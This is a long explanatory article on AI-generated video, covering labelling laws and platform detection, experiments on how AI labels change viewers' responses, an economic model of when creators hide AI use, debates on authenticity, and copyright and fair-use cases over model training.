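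China's rules are broader. Since 1 September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden data in the file. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to label its output.

A company can comply with some of these rules without many people noticing the disclosure. Google is adding a panel called "How this ad was made" to adverts on Search, YouTube and Discover, but people have to open a menu to see it. A label may appear on the advert itself where local law requires one. Elsewhere, a viewer who objects to AI adverts would have to open the menu on each advert to check.

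### How labels get lost

Platforms can label a clip automatically if the file records where it came from. The file can carry provenance metadata, such as C2PA credentials, which are signed records of how it was made and edited. It can also carry a watermark hidden in the picture, such as Google's SynthID. According to LeeYouk, a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, and editing can make a watermark harder to detect. A credential also proves only who signed the record, so it can't establish that the events in a video happened.

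Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well platforms label AI-generated content by uploading the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard provenance signals, but the platforms labelled only 61 per cent of them. They also commonly removed the signals after upload, so clips that people download and repost elsewhere often lack them. Labelling seems to have improved, though. In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which used output from fewer companies' models, YouTube labelled about half the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14 per cent.

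The same audit examined posts by ordinary users on sensitive subjects. Experts identified the deepfakes in a set of 500 posts. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of them. The posts came from searches for risky topics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often platforms label comedy sketches or adverts. But if platforms fail to label two-thirds of the material that regulators most want them to catch, viewers can't assume that an unlabelled clip is real.

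In one experiment that LeeYouk reviews, labelling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. The labels also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Partial labelling may therefore mislead people about unlabelled content.

### What people do when they see a label

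Experiments on labels disagree, partly because they tested very different things. Researchers at New York University (NYU) and Emory University ran banner adverts across Google's advertising network for *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025). The research company MediaScience tested video adverts, as TV Tech's *Study* reports. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

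| | Banner adverts | Video adverts | News article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Web users in a field test | 900 US respondents | 3,861 British adults |
| Label | Disclosure that AI generated or edited the advert | Text for part or all of the advert, or an icon throughout | A sentence naming ChatGPT as the author, with an icon |
| What fell | Clicks, by up to 31.5 per cent | Nothing significantly | Perceived accuracy, by 0.163 on a five-point scale; interest in the policy, by 0.096 on a four-point scale |
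| What did not fall significantly | Not applicable | Brand choice, brand attitude, brand recognition, memory, liking, perceived quality | Support for the policy |

The 31.5 per cent fall in clicks compares labelled AI adverts with unlabelled adverts by human designers, rather than with the same AI adverts unlabelled, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Without a label, fully AI-generated adverts drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than the human-made ones. So if a human-made advert gets 100 clicks, a fully AI-generated one gets up to 119 without a label and about 68.5 with one. Labelling it then loses 50.5 of the 119 clicks, or 42 per cent. This estimate is rough because both percentages are maximums and may come from different adverts. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* gives the 31.5 per cent without a baseline, so a reader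 could take it as a fall from 119 to about 82. On either reading, the labelled AI advert gets fewer clicks than the human-made one.

People in the experiments also rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them, so the label itself seems to be responsible. Looking AI-made may have a similar effect on adverts, since *AI Disguise* found that AI images raise clicks only if they do not "look like AI".

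MediaScience's result is reassuring for advertisers, but it can't rule out a moderate penalty. If the company divided its 900 respondents evenly among the four labels and an unlabelled control, each group had 180 people, too few for a fall from 50 to 42 per cent in the share choosing a brand to be statistically significant. MediaScience also developed MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that took part in the study, so it gains if advertisers stop worrying about labels.

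People noticed the labels, which makes the result more convincing. Text in the first three seconds raised awareness that the advert was AI-generated by 28 per cent, and text throughout raised it by 36 per cent. The icon was the most popular format, preferred by 42 per cent of respondents, but it raised awareness the least. A company that wanted to comply with the law without drawing attention to its use of AI would therefore choose an icon if the rules allowed it.

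Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different outcomes. A slight doubt may be enough to put someone off the small effort of clicking on a banner, but it need not affect whether they remember a video advert or which brand they choose afterwards. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that readers thought the labelled article less accurate and were less interested in learning about the policy, but their support for the policy hardly changed. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes another experiment in which labels made no significant difference to how far AI-written messages changed people's views on public policy. Labels seem to affect what people think of a piece of content more than what they think of its subject. However, this does not fit MediaScience's finding that labels did not significantly reduce how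 much respondents liked the adverts.

The medium may also matter, since the movement, sound and story in a video compete with a label for attention more than a still banner image does. None of these experiments tested a film or series, where people have usually decided what to watch before they see a label on screen. A notice in a trailer or on a streaming menu would reach them earlier and could have a larger effect.

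The label's wording and people's familiarity with AI also affect the result. The label on the news article attributed the whole report to ChatGPT, implying that no human had edited it. People tend to assume full automation even from vaguer labels, and in an experiment that LeeYouk cites, this assumption led readers to distrust headlines with AI labels. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. This reduced the loss of perceived accuracy, which their figures imply was roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when 53 per cent of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. Surprise may explain some of the loss, which could be smaller now that the technology is familiar.

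*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. This result is hard to interpret because the labels were not assigned at random, and creators may be more willing to disclose AI when they expect their followers not to mind.

### When the label is false

Automatic labelling makes mistakes, so it matters whether viewers can resist a wrong label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people while they viewed 240 portraits, half of them AI-generated. Each portrait appeared for four seconds with the label "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, and some of the labels were false.

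Brain responses were about the same for real and generated faces but varied with the labels. An early response, 200 to 350 milliseconds after the face appeared, tended to be larger for labelled faces, whether or not the label was true. A later response, which psychologists associate with re-evaluating what one sees, tended to be larger when the label was false. The researchers conclude that viewers' responses depended more on the label than on whether the face was real, and that viewers had little basis for rejecting a false label.

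The evidence for this is weak. For both brain responses, the range of plausible effects included zero, and the researchers did not test whether labels changed trust. The generated faces came from a set that other people had already judged to look artificial, so the experiment can't show how people respond to convincing ones. If false labels did produce a stronger response, viewers may have sensed that something was wrong rather than been fooled. The eye-tracking results are firmer. People looked at labelled faces in more, shorter glances but spent no more time on them overall, so a label does change how people examine a picture.

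### When it pays to hide AI

A company that has used AI may be tempted to deny it. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a company that said it did or did not use AI. In every version, the insurer later paid out less than the customer had hoped, and the customer learned whether it had really used AI to calculate the cover. Participants then rated the company and their intention to renew on seven-point scales.

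| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the company | Intention to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 |
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla emphasise the large gap between an honest denial (3.39) and a false one (2.12). But a company that has already used AI can only choose between admitting it (2.49) and being caught falsely denying it (2.12), a much smaller gap. For intention to renew, the gap almost disappears. Using AI caused most of the damage in this experiment, and lying about it added little. Viewers might react differently to a film studio, since a generated background does not expose anyone to medical costs.

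*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models the same temptation mathematically on a video or social media platform. A piece of AI work has quality $v$, which determines what it earns. If the creator labels it, viewers value it at $fv$, where $f$ is between 0 and 1. If the creator hides the AI and nobody finds out, viewers value it at $v$. If the platform detects the AI, viewers discount the work twice, once for being AI and once for the concealment, and value it at $kfv$, where $k$ is also between 0 and 1.

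Suppose that $v$ is 10, $f$ is 0.7 and $k$ is 0.8. Labelled work is worth 7, undetected work 10 and detected work 5.6. If the platform detects hidden AI with probability $\beta$, concealment is worth $5.6\beta + 10(1-\beta)$ on average. This exceeds 7 as long as

$$\beta < \frac{1-f}{1-kf} = \frac{0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68.$$

Concealing the use of AI therefore benefits a creator until the chance of detection reaches about 68 per cent. The platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested labelled 61 per cent of uploads, and the uploaded files still carried their provenance signals. A creator who removed the signals first would presumably be less likely to be detected.

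The label experiments give some idea of realistic values for $f$. The NYU and Emory results imply about 0.58 for banner adverts (68.5 ÷ 119), which raises the break-even point to 79 per cent if $k$ stays at 0.8. If MediaScience is right about video adverts, $f$ is close to 1 and advertisers have almost nothing to gain by hiding AI. $k$ is less certain. The insurance experiment suggests that advertisers who are caught may lose few sales beyond those already lost by using AI. As $k$ approaches 1, the break-even point approaches 100 per cent, and hiding AI is nearly always more profitable than disclosing it.

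Audiences that dislike AI most give creators the strongest reason to hide it. With $k$ at 0.8, a creator whose viewers value labelled work at 90 per cent of its quality should disclose once the chance of detection passes 36 per cent. If viewers value it at 30 per cent, the threshold is 92 per cent. Some creators with hostile audiences will avoid AI, as Wu and colleagues also find, but those who use it anyway are the least likely to disclose it. Voluntary labels will therefore be most common where viewers object to AI least, so comparisons of labelled and unlabelled posts, like the one on TikTok, may underestimate the label penalty.

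In the model, the platform is as likely to misclassify human work as AI work, so at 68 per cent accuracy it would flag 32 per cent of human work by mistake. Every falsely accused creator then wins a free appeal, which is a generous assumption for human creators. On a service without appeals, they would face the discount $f$ for AI they never used.

Penalties make concealment less attractive. If the platform or a regulator takes $p$ from anyone it catches, the break-even chance of detection in the example falls to $3/(4.4+p)$. A penalty of 2 lowers it from 68 to 47 per cent. A penalty of 10, the full value of the undetected work, lowers it to 21 per cent, so even the 33 per cent labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes would deter concealment, provided that every creator caught paid the penalty. Platforms may not want to impose such penalties. In Wu and colleagues'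 model, a platform takes a share of what each work earns, so it loses money whenever detection lowers the value of a good AI video, and the penalty that maximises its profit is zero once AI work is good enough.

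## Authenticity: why origin matters when two clips look the same

Creators gain by hiding their use of AI only if viewers value a work less once they know AI was used. That reaction can look irrational, since the picture and sound are the same either way. Viewers who try to explain it often say the work isn't authentic. Authenticity has at least four meanings: documentary truth (the event happened), authorship (a person made the work and meant it), performance (a person did the acting, singing or speaking) and candour (the maker is honest about the process).

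In this invented example, a one-minute clip shows an old woman in her kitchen describing the flood that destroyed her village. She might look and sound the same in all five of these versions.

| How the clip came about | Documentary truth | Authorship | Performance | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her grandson films her telling the story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After her death he scripts it from her letters, a model generates her, and a caption explains this | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
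| The same, without the caption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An actress plays her in a feature film about an imaginary flood | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model invents the flood, the words and the woman, and an account posts the clip as real | No | No | No | No |

A caption would stop the third version from misleading viewers, but the clip would still lack a human performance. Labels will therefore satisfy people who object to being misled, while people who want human performers can use them to avoid the clip. Whether the grandmother would have agreed to the second version is a question of consent, which is separate from all four meanings.

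### Two identical films

Suppose two fiction films are identical in every frame and sound. A crew spent ten weeks shooting the first with actors, and a model generated the second from someone's typed description of the story. Both films have accurate credits and neither claims that its events happened, so they differ only in authorship and performance. Is there a good reason to value the first film more?

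Philosophers have debated much the same question about forged paintings. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* describes the view, held by Alfred Lessing and Arthur Koestler, that forgery makes no aesthetic difference. If nobody can tell a forgery from an original by looking, the two have the same visible qualities and so the same artistic merit. Koestler thought that people who want an original but not an indistinguishable reproduction are confused or snobbish. On this view the two films are equally good, and a viewer who weeps at one but dismisses the other is reacting to how they were made.

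Dutton disagrees, and gives the example of a listener called Smith who is dazzled by the speed and accuracy of a recording of Liszt. A friend then tells Smith that the pianist played at practice tempo and that engineers sped up the tape. Smith is disappointed, and Dutton thinks he is right to be. Every work of art, in Dutton's account, is the result of a human performance, even if the audience never sees it take place. Artists solve problems within limits, and people can't judge whether an artist succeeded without some idea of what the artist did and what the limits were. Schubert's song "Erlkönig", for example, solves the problem of setting a poem with three voices to music. A piece of driftwood may be just as pleasing, but it can't be witty or economical, because nobody made it. Forgers therefore misrepresent what somebody achieved, as well as who made the work.

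This argument is more an objection to misrepresentation than to machines. Dutton allows that Smith may admire the engineer instead, and that airbrushes and synthesisers have changed what counts as an achievement without making achievement irrelevant. The makers of an honestly credited AI film can ask viewers to judge them on what they did, which may include much choosing and cutting. In the thought experiment, though, the second film's maker did very little. Dutton reports a 1977 remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that fits this case. Walton said that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, and that the speeded-up recording is similarly too easy to impress anyone.

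The dispute depends on whether people watch films for the achievement in them. Dutton thinks an interest in origins is part of the concept of art, so someone who doesn't care who made a painting has stopped treating it as art. Lessing's supporters could accept this and reply that much viewing has little to do with art in that sense, since few people watch a shoe advert to admire its makers' skill. Dutton's argument should therefore matter most where audiences admire skill, as with acting, singing and stunts, and least for background details such as a cloudy sky behind a car.

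Visual effects take great skill, yet YouGov's respondents mostly accepted AI-generated effects and rejected AI-generated actors, so respect for skill doesn't fully explain their views. A feeling of contact with another person may account for the difference. *Moral echoes* (2026), a paper on emotional responses to music, points out that music moves listeners partly through empathy and other processes they use in social life, and that they can imagine musicians' feelings. The same is probably true of actors and much less true of visual effects.

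### Hours of work and the artist's hand

In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues published three experiments on the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. People rated a poem more highly if they thought the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4. Others compared two abstract paintings and tended to prefer whichever one they were told had taken 26 hours rather than 4. People also gave a piece of medieval armour higher ratings if they thought the blacksmith had needed 110 hours rather than 15. This difference was larger when they saw a blurred picture of the armour, so people seem to rely more on effort when quality is hard to judge directly.

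FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records that Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in 2023. They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result, and a revised second attempt gave mixed results.

People's response to effort also depends on what they believe about art. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group took long hours as a sign of quality. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* found the reverse for everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c". In three experiments, students rated simple drawings lower when they believed the drawings had taken a lot of effort. If the same holds for video, viewers will mind the ease of generation more in a feature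 film than in a joke clip from a friend. That would fit Hub's finding that people are more comfortable with personal uses of AI than with commercial ones.

Effort is only part of what people value in an original. *Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals more than identical duplicates. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes one in which 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they tended to value the paintings about equally. The others read that one artist had copied the other's painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high.

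In another experiment, 256 participants read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either through a hands-on process or one that relied on machinery. Hands-on work raised the value of the bronze much more than that of the furniture. Newman (2013) argues in *The duality of art* that effort does not explain this kind of result, because people still preferred the work with more physical contact when the total effort was the same. Participants also valued an authorised reproduction less if the artist's assistant had made it instead of the artist. Newman compares this to contagion, the belief that an object takes on something of a person who has touched it.

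Contagion should matter less for films than for bronzes, because no actor has touched the file that a viewer streams. But a filmed performance, unlike a generated one, records what somebody's body did, which may be another reason people object more to generated actors than to generated scenery. These experiments can't establish that. They are also limited because Newman and Bloom asked what objects were worth in imaginary situations. People may put a low price on a copy because they expect other buyers to, even if they would enjoy looking at it just as much.

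### One work, two labels

The closest real test of the identical films is an experiment in which everyone sees the same work but is told different things about who made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many such experiments. Participants liked the same paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, profundity and worth, when they were labelled as AI-made. In one experiment the ratings fell even though participants said they could not tell AI work from human work. Researchers have found similar effects in music.

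The effect in music depends on the genre. According to *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of this research, people liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them. For electronic music, naming AI as the composer did not consistently reduce liking. Listeners may mind AI less in a genre that has always depended on machines, or the label may bother them only when it doesn't match what they hear.

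For film, the best evidence comes from pitches for unmade films. Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal*, showed 500 people film pitches written by AI, including its choice of director and cast. Half the participants knew that AI had produced the pitches, according to ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*. The two halves expected to enjoy the films about equally and were about equally likely to want to see them. Yet most of YouGov's respondents had objected to AI-written scripts. A pitch is much less than a script, and these pitches implied that people would direct and act in the films, so participants had no reason to expect films without human actors.

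In *This Video Was Made by AI*, Lau describes a study of short online videos in which disclosing the use of AI raised engagement but lowered viewers' opinion of the quality. The two results are compatible if people watch labelled clips out of curiosity, which may not last once such clips are common.

Experiments on written fiction have produced mixed results. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports two studies, with 423 and 1,280 participants, in which disclosing AI use made readers' judgements of creative writing more negative rather than more ambivalent. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels had no reliable effect on enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend the story, and all the differences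 were small. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because with about 85 people in each group, Todasco and Cesare could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more and could easily have missed a small negative effect of the AI label.

The labels did change readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, which were about 148 minutes with the human label and far lower with the AI label. Readers who assumed more effort also enjoyed the story more. But if assumed effort had much influence on enjoyment, the AI label should have reduced enjoyment too, and it did not. The link more likely arises partly because people who like a story assume it took longer to write.

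How people treat a labelled story may differ from what they say about it. Johnson (2025), writing about his own study in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, reports that participants said they preferred human-written stories, yet most spent as much time and money reading a story labelled as AI-generated as one labelled as human-written.

Where a gap does appear, people may be marking AI work down or marking human work up. Researchers need a version with no label to tell which, but most compare only the two labels. Todasco and Cesare included an unlabelled version but found no reliable gap to explain. In another design that *Beauty Is Human* describes, people rate an image without knowing its origin, and their ratings fall when they learn that AI made it. The fall may reflect a penalty for AI or the loss of a bonus for a human maker, because *Beauty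 Is Human* also found that people tend to credit unlabelled works they like to humans. Newman and Bloom's participants seem to have made both adjustments, marking the original up and the copy down.

If audiences already assume that people made what they enjoy, sellers of human work will gain little from a "made by people" label, and audiences will value unlabelled AI work more than they would if they knew its origin. That could change as AI work becomes more common and people stop assuming that unlabelled films are human-made.

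### Computer graphics, habit and bad work

A common reply is that cinema has always been artificial. Northeastern Global News offers two precedents. Charlie Chaplin refused for years to make a sound film, until *The Great Dictator* in 1940. Hollywood craftspeople feared that computer-generated imagery would replace them when it arrived in films such as *Jurassic Park*, but audiences accepted both sound and the new imagery.

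The precedents do show that viewers don't object to artifice in itself. Animation is an even better example, because audiences love it although it has no photographed performances. But animators design and time every movement, and voice actors speak the lines. Computer graphics also changed who did the work but left plenty for people to do. Neither case shows how audiences would respond to a film with almost no human authorship or performance. The comparison is most convincing for AI-generated effects, which most people already accept. It is harder to apply to in-between cases such as *The Brutalist*, where AI adjusted the actors' Hungarian pronunciation but the actors gave the performances.

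A related reply is that people will get used to AI. Dutton thought that if speeding up piano recordings became normal, listeners would stop praising the pianist's fingers and start praising the record company's "marvellous tempo-engineering". The results for electronic music give this some support, as does Todasco and Cesare's finding that readers with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story with an AI label. But Ipsos has found little sign of Americans becoming more accepting, and young adults, who are unlikely to be the least familiar with AI, are often the most hostile. Dutton's prediction would also require audiences to learn what the makers of generated films do well or badly, and most viewers see only the result and can't tell how many attempts it took.

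Outside the laboratory, poor quality probably explains many of the complaints about authenticity. Somebody who has scrolled past hundreds of poor AI clips may reasonably treat an AI label as a warning, much as people used effort to judge armour they could not see clearly. Quality can't explain the penalty found in experiments, because everyone in them judged the same work. Better tools should weaken objections to quality, but not objections to the absence of a human actor.

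### When the film claims to be true

Documentary makers face the strictest version of the problem, because their audiences also expect documentary truth. Bötel-Azzinnaro (2025), in a thesis on nonfiction film, describes an implicit contract under which the images have an "indexical link to reality". An image has such a link if the thing it shows helped to cause it, as when light from a real flood hits a camera's sensor. The contract therefore requires more than that the event took place. The captioned clip of the grandmother tells a true story, but it is not evidence, and it becomes a false record if somebody reposts it without the caption.

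In March 2025 the International Documentary Association, the Sundance Institute, the Archival Producers Alliance and Google surveyed 146 independent documentary filmmakers about AI. *Filmmaker Survey* (Tyner, Kozanecka and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 per cent thought it important to tell funders how they use AI, and 68 per cent to tell audiences. Fewer saw a need to explain how AI affects a film's artistic approach (49 per cent to funders, 36 per cent to audiences) or what harm it might do to participants or their communities (45 and 35 per cent). Respondents chose items from a list, so those who left one unticked did not necessarily oppose disclosing it. The survey is small, and nothing suggests its respondents were a random sample of documentary makers.

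Their worries match the contract that Bötel-Azzinnaro describes. On a five-point scale, they rated their concern about inaccurate representation at 4.1, about losing audiences' trust at 4.0 and about the effect on labour at 3.9. They were also more willing to use AI in preparation than in the finished film. While 64 per cent intended to use it for proposals and for research, 79 per cent did not intend to use it for the score, 66 per cent for the script or 64 per cent for narration. Only 26 per cent planned to avoid it entirely.

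Filmmakers sometimes need to hide a participant's identity, and the questionnaire includes using a generated face to do it. This is a hard case for any strict rule, because the face can protect a frightened witness while keeping more expression than a blur would, and the testimony is still real. A clear notice that the face is generated seems enough to make this honest, so even in documentary a generated image can be acceptable if it makes no false claim.

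As a result of the survey, the organisers added optional questions about AI to an application form that documentary makers use to seek funding. Funders can use the answers to turn a film down before it has an audience.

### Stricter makers, more relaxed viewers

People who publish factual work under their own names may also trust AI less than their audience does. *PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns an academic paper into a short video with a generated script, voice and pictures. In the study, 18 researchers and 100 members of the public watched three AI-made videos about the same paper, one from PaperTok and two from other services. On a five-point scale of trust in using AI to communicate science, the public averaged 3.22 and the researchers 2.67. The researchers answered before they tried the tool on their own papers, so bad experiences with it can't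 explain their lower trust.

Knowing that AI had made the videos lowered trust for 12 of the 18 researchers but only 36 of the 100 viewers, while 55 viewers said it had no effect. With so few researchers, this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level, but the comments were consistent with it. Researchers worried that audiences would dismiss a video that seemed "too AI-ish", and one would have been ashamed to show theirs to the research participants. Viewers cared more about whether a video was clear, engaging and well made, and mostly objected to AI when an obvious mistake made them notice it.

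The researchers had more to lose than the viewers because a garbled video would damage their own reputations. If film and advertising professionals misjudge their audiences in the same way, some will avoid uses of AI that most viewers would tolerate.

Some of the researchers were also uneasy about taking credit. PaperTok ends each video with a screen that names the paper's authors and then the person who created the video "with PaperTok". All 18 liked the screen, but several thought "created" exaggerated their role. One felt "more like an approver" and preferred "compiled by". Another deleted their own name, leaving PaperTok as the sole creator.

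## Copyright in the works that video models learn from and imitate

A generated clip may also draw on the films its model learned from, and the owners of those films make two copyright claims. The training claim is that a developer copied their films without permission to build the model. The output claim is that the model produces recognisable characters or scenes from those films. Studios usually bring both claims in one lawsuit, but a company can be liable for either one alone.

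A video model can raise copyright problems through the footage used to train it or through the videos it generates. Suppose a small studio owns a cartoon about Captain Marrow, a badger in a red coat. One developer downloads every episode from a pirate site to train a video model, then adds a filter that blocks red-coated badgers. Its customers never see the captain, but the developer has still copied the episodes. A rival trains its model lawfully on footage it has paid for, none of which shows the captain. A customer then uploads a picture of him, and the rival's model generates a video of the studio's character dancing.

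Alcon Entertainment, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla and Warner Bros. Discovery in 2024 over a promotional image that resembled the film. Alcon alleges that the companies made the image with AI after Alcon had refused them permission. Its objection to the imitation would be the same however the model had learned. The website Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026 in its *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026).

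### Whether training is theft

Critics often describe training as theft. The word is loose, because a developer who copies a film leaves the owner with the original, but the argument behind it has four clear premises:

1. Developers made copies of the films.
2. The owners did not consent.
3. No legal rule excuses the copying.
4. The copying harms the owners.

Few developers deny making copies. Alibaba's engineers, for example, needed the video files to crop logos out of their training data. Developers argue that the finished model contains only numbers adjusted during training, and no films. Copyright owners answer that a model able to draw a character in close detail must have kept something of it. Some developers also argue that American copyright law does not cover training that took place abroad, as one defendant did according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble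 moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026).

Developers say that asking everyone for consent is impossible. Jenifer Wallis, a lawyer, recounts that Meta planned to spend $100 million on licences for books and gave up when it found no central system for buying them at scale. This difficulty is a reason to excuse copying without consent, but it does not mean that the owners consented. The argument is also less convincing for feature films than for books, since a few studios own many of the best-known films and employ lawyers to sell the rights. It is more convincing for the millions of clips that ordinary people post online.

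Countries differ on whether the law allows copying works to train video models. In the United States, fair use may permit it, depending partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original work.

Copyright owners describe the harm in three ways. A generated clip might replace the original, as a free Captain Marrow cartoon would. A developer that copies without a licence also deprives the owner of the licence fee. Generated work might also crowd the market without resembling any particular work, which lawyers call market dilution. If children watch 1,000 hours of cartoons a week and generated ones take 300 of those hours, Captain Marrow's owner loses viewers even if none of the generated cartoons resembles Captain Marrow.

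Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, rejects all three in a case about OpenAI's language models. He argues that the models do not substitute for the works they learned from, that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses (uses with a new purpose or character), and that dilution is a speculative, collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. Dilution is probably easier to argue for video, because generated video competes with studio productions for viewers' time. But a studio would have to show that people watch generated video instead of its own. If audiences avoid AI films, as many tell pollsters they will, studios would lose their best evidence of harm.

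Developers also compare a model to a film student, who learns from thousands of films without a licence. But the student has usually paid to see them and can't produce a million clips a week. The comparison also doesn't justify a developer's model drawing Chewbacca, because a student who sold drawings of Chewbacca would be infringing too.

### Fair use in American courts

American judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors together, not by counting how many favor each side. The factors are the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is transformative or commercial; the nature of the copied work, with more protection for creative than for factual works; the amount copied; and the effect on the work's market.

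The only appeal ruling on AI training concerns a legal search engine built by Ross Intelligence to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. Ross's product never showed customers a headnote, only passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. The trial judge still held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeal court agreed that the use was not fair. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner.

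Two trial judges in California had ruled for developers in June 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that one found it fair use for Anthropic to train language models on books, but not to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. In the other case, 13 authors sued Meta. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria thought Meta's use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) takes Chhabria's view to be that training is "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's victory to "poor lawyering".

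| Factor | Ross (trial ruling) | Anthropic (training only) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Owner | Owner |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Fair |

The Ross column is based on Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. In each case, the party that won on the purpose and market effect factors won overall. The nature of the work did not change the outcome, which matters for studios because a highly creative film is strongest on that factor.

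The judges disagree most sharply about licence fees. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the trial judge in Ross thought harm to a potential market for training data was enough. The two California judges would not count lost licence fees, because that reasoning is circular. Every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee if the law entitles the owner to one. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replies that a robust market in training licences already exists. Sag objects that some of those licences only buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit.

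None of these rulings is about video. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, sees the appeal ruling as a threat to generative AI companies, but Ross's product generated nothing and competed with the database it copied. A video developer can argue that its tool makes new things, though studios can respond that it makes entertainment, as they do. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect expression that is inseparable from its idea. Merger problems arise with short legal summaries but rarely with films.

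The next major ruling may come from the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, where both sides were arguing about fair use in October 2026. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supports the developers, calls the lawsuits the most important opportunity yet to resolve the fair-use question. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

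### The EU, Britain and Japan

The European Union has more specific rules. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysing them by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners who publish online must reserve it in a form that software can read. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

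An opt-out makes copyright owners responsible for reserving their rights. This is easier for a studio that controls one website than for a film-maker whose scenes fans have posted in hundreds of places without a reservation. European courts may also limit what the exception covers. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the exception did not excuse this. The same reasoning might apply to a video model that reproduces a scene almost exactly.

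Britain's exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trains a commercial model there generally needs permission. The government proposed an EU-style opt-out in December 2024 but backed away from it after artists protested. The current rule applies only to training done in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its training claim for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also held that Stability's model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. If the ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it to British customers.

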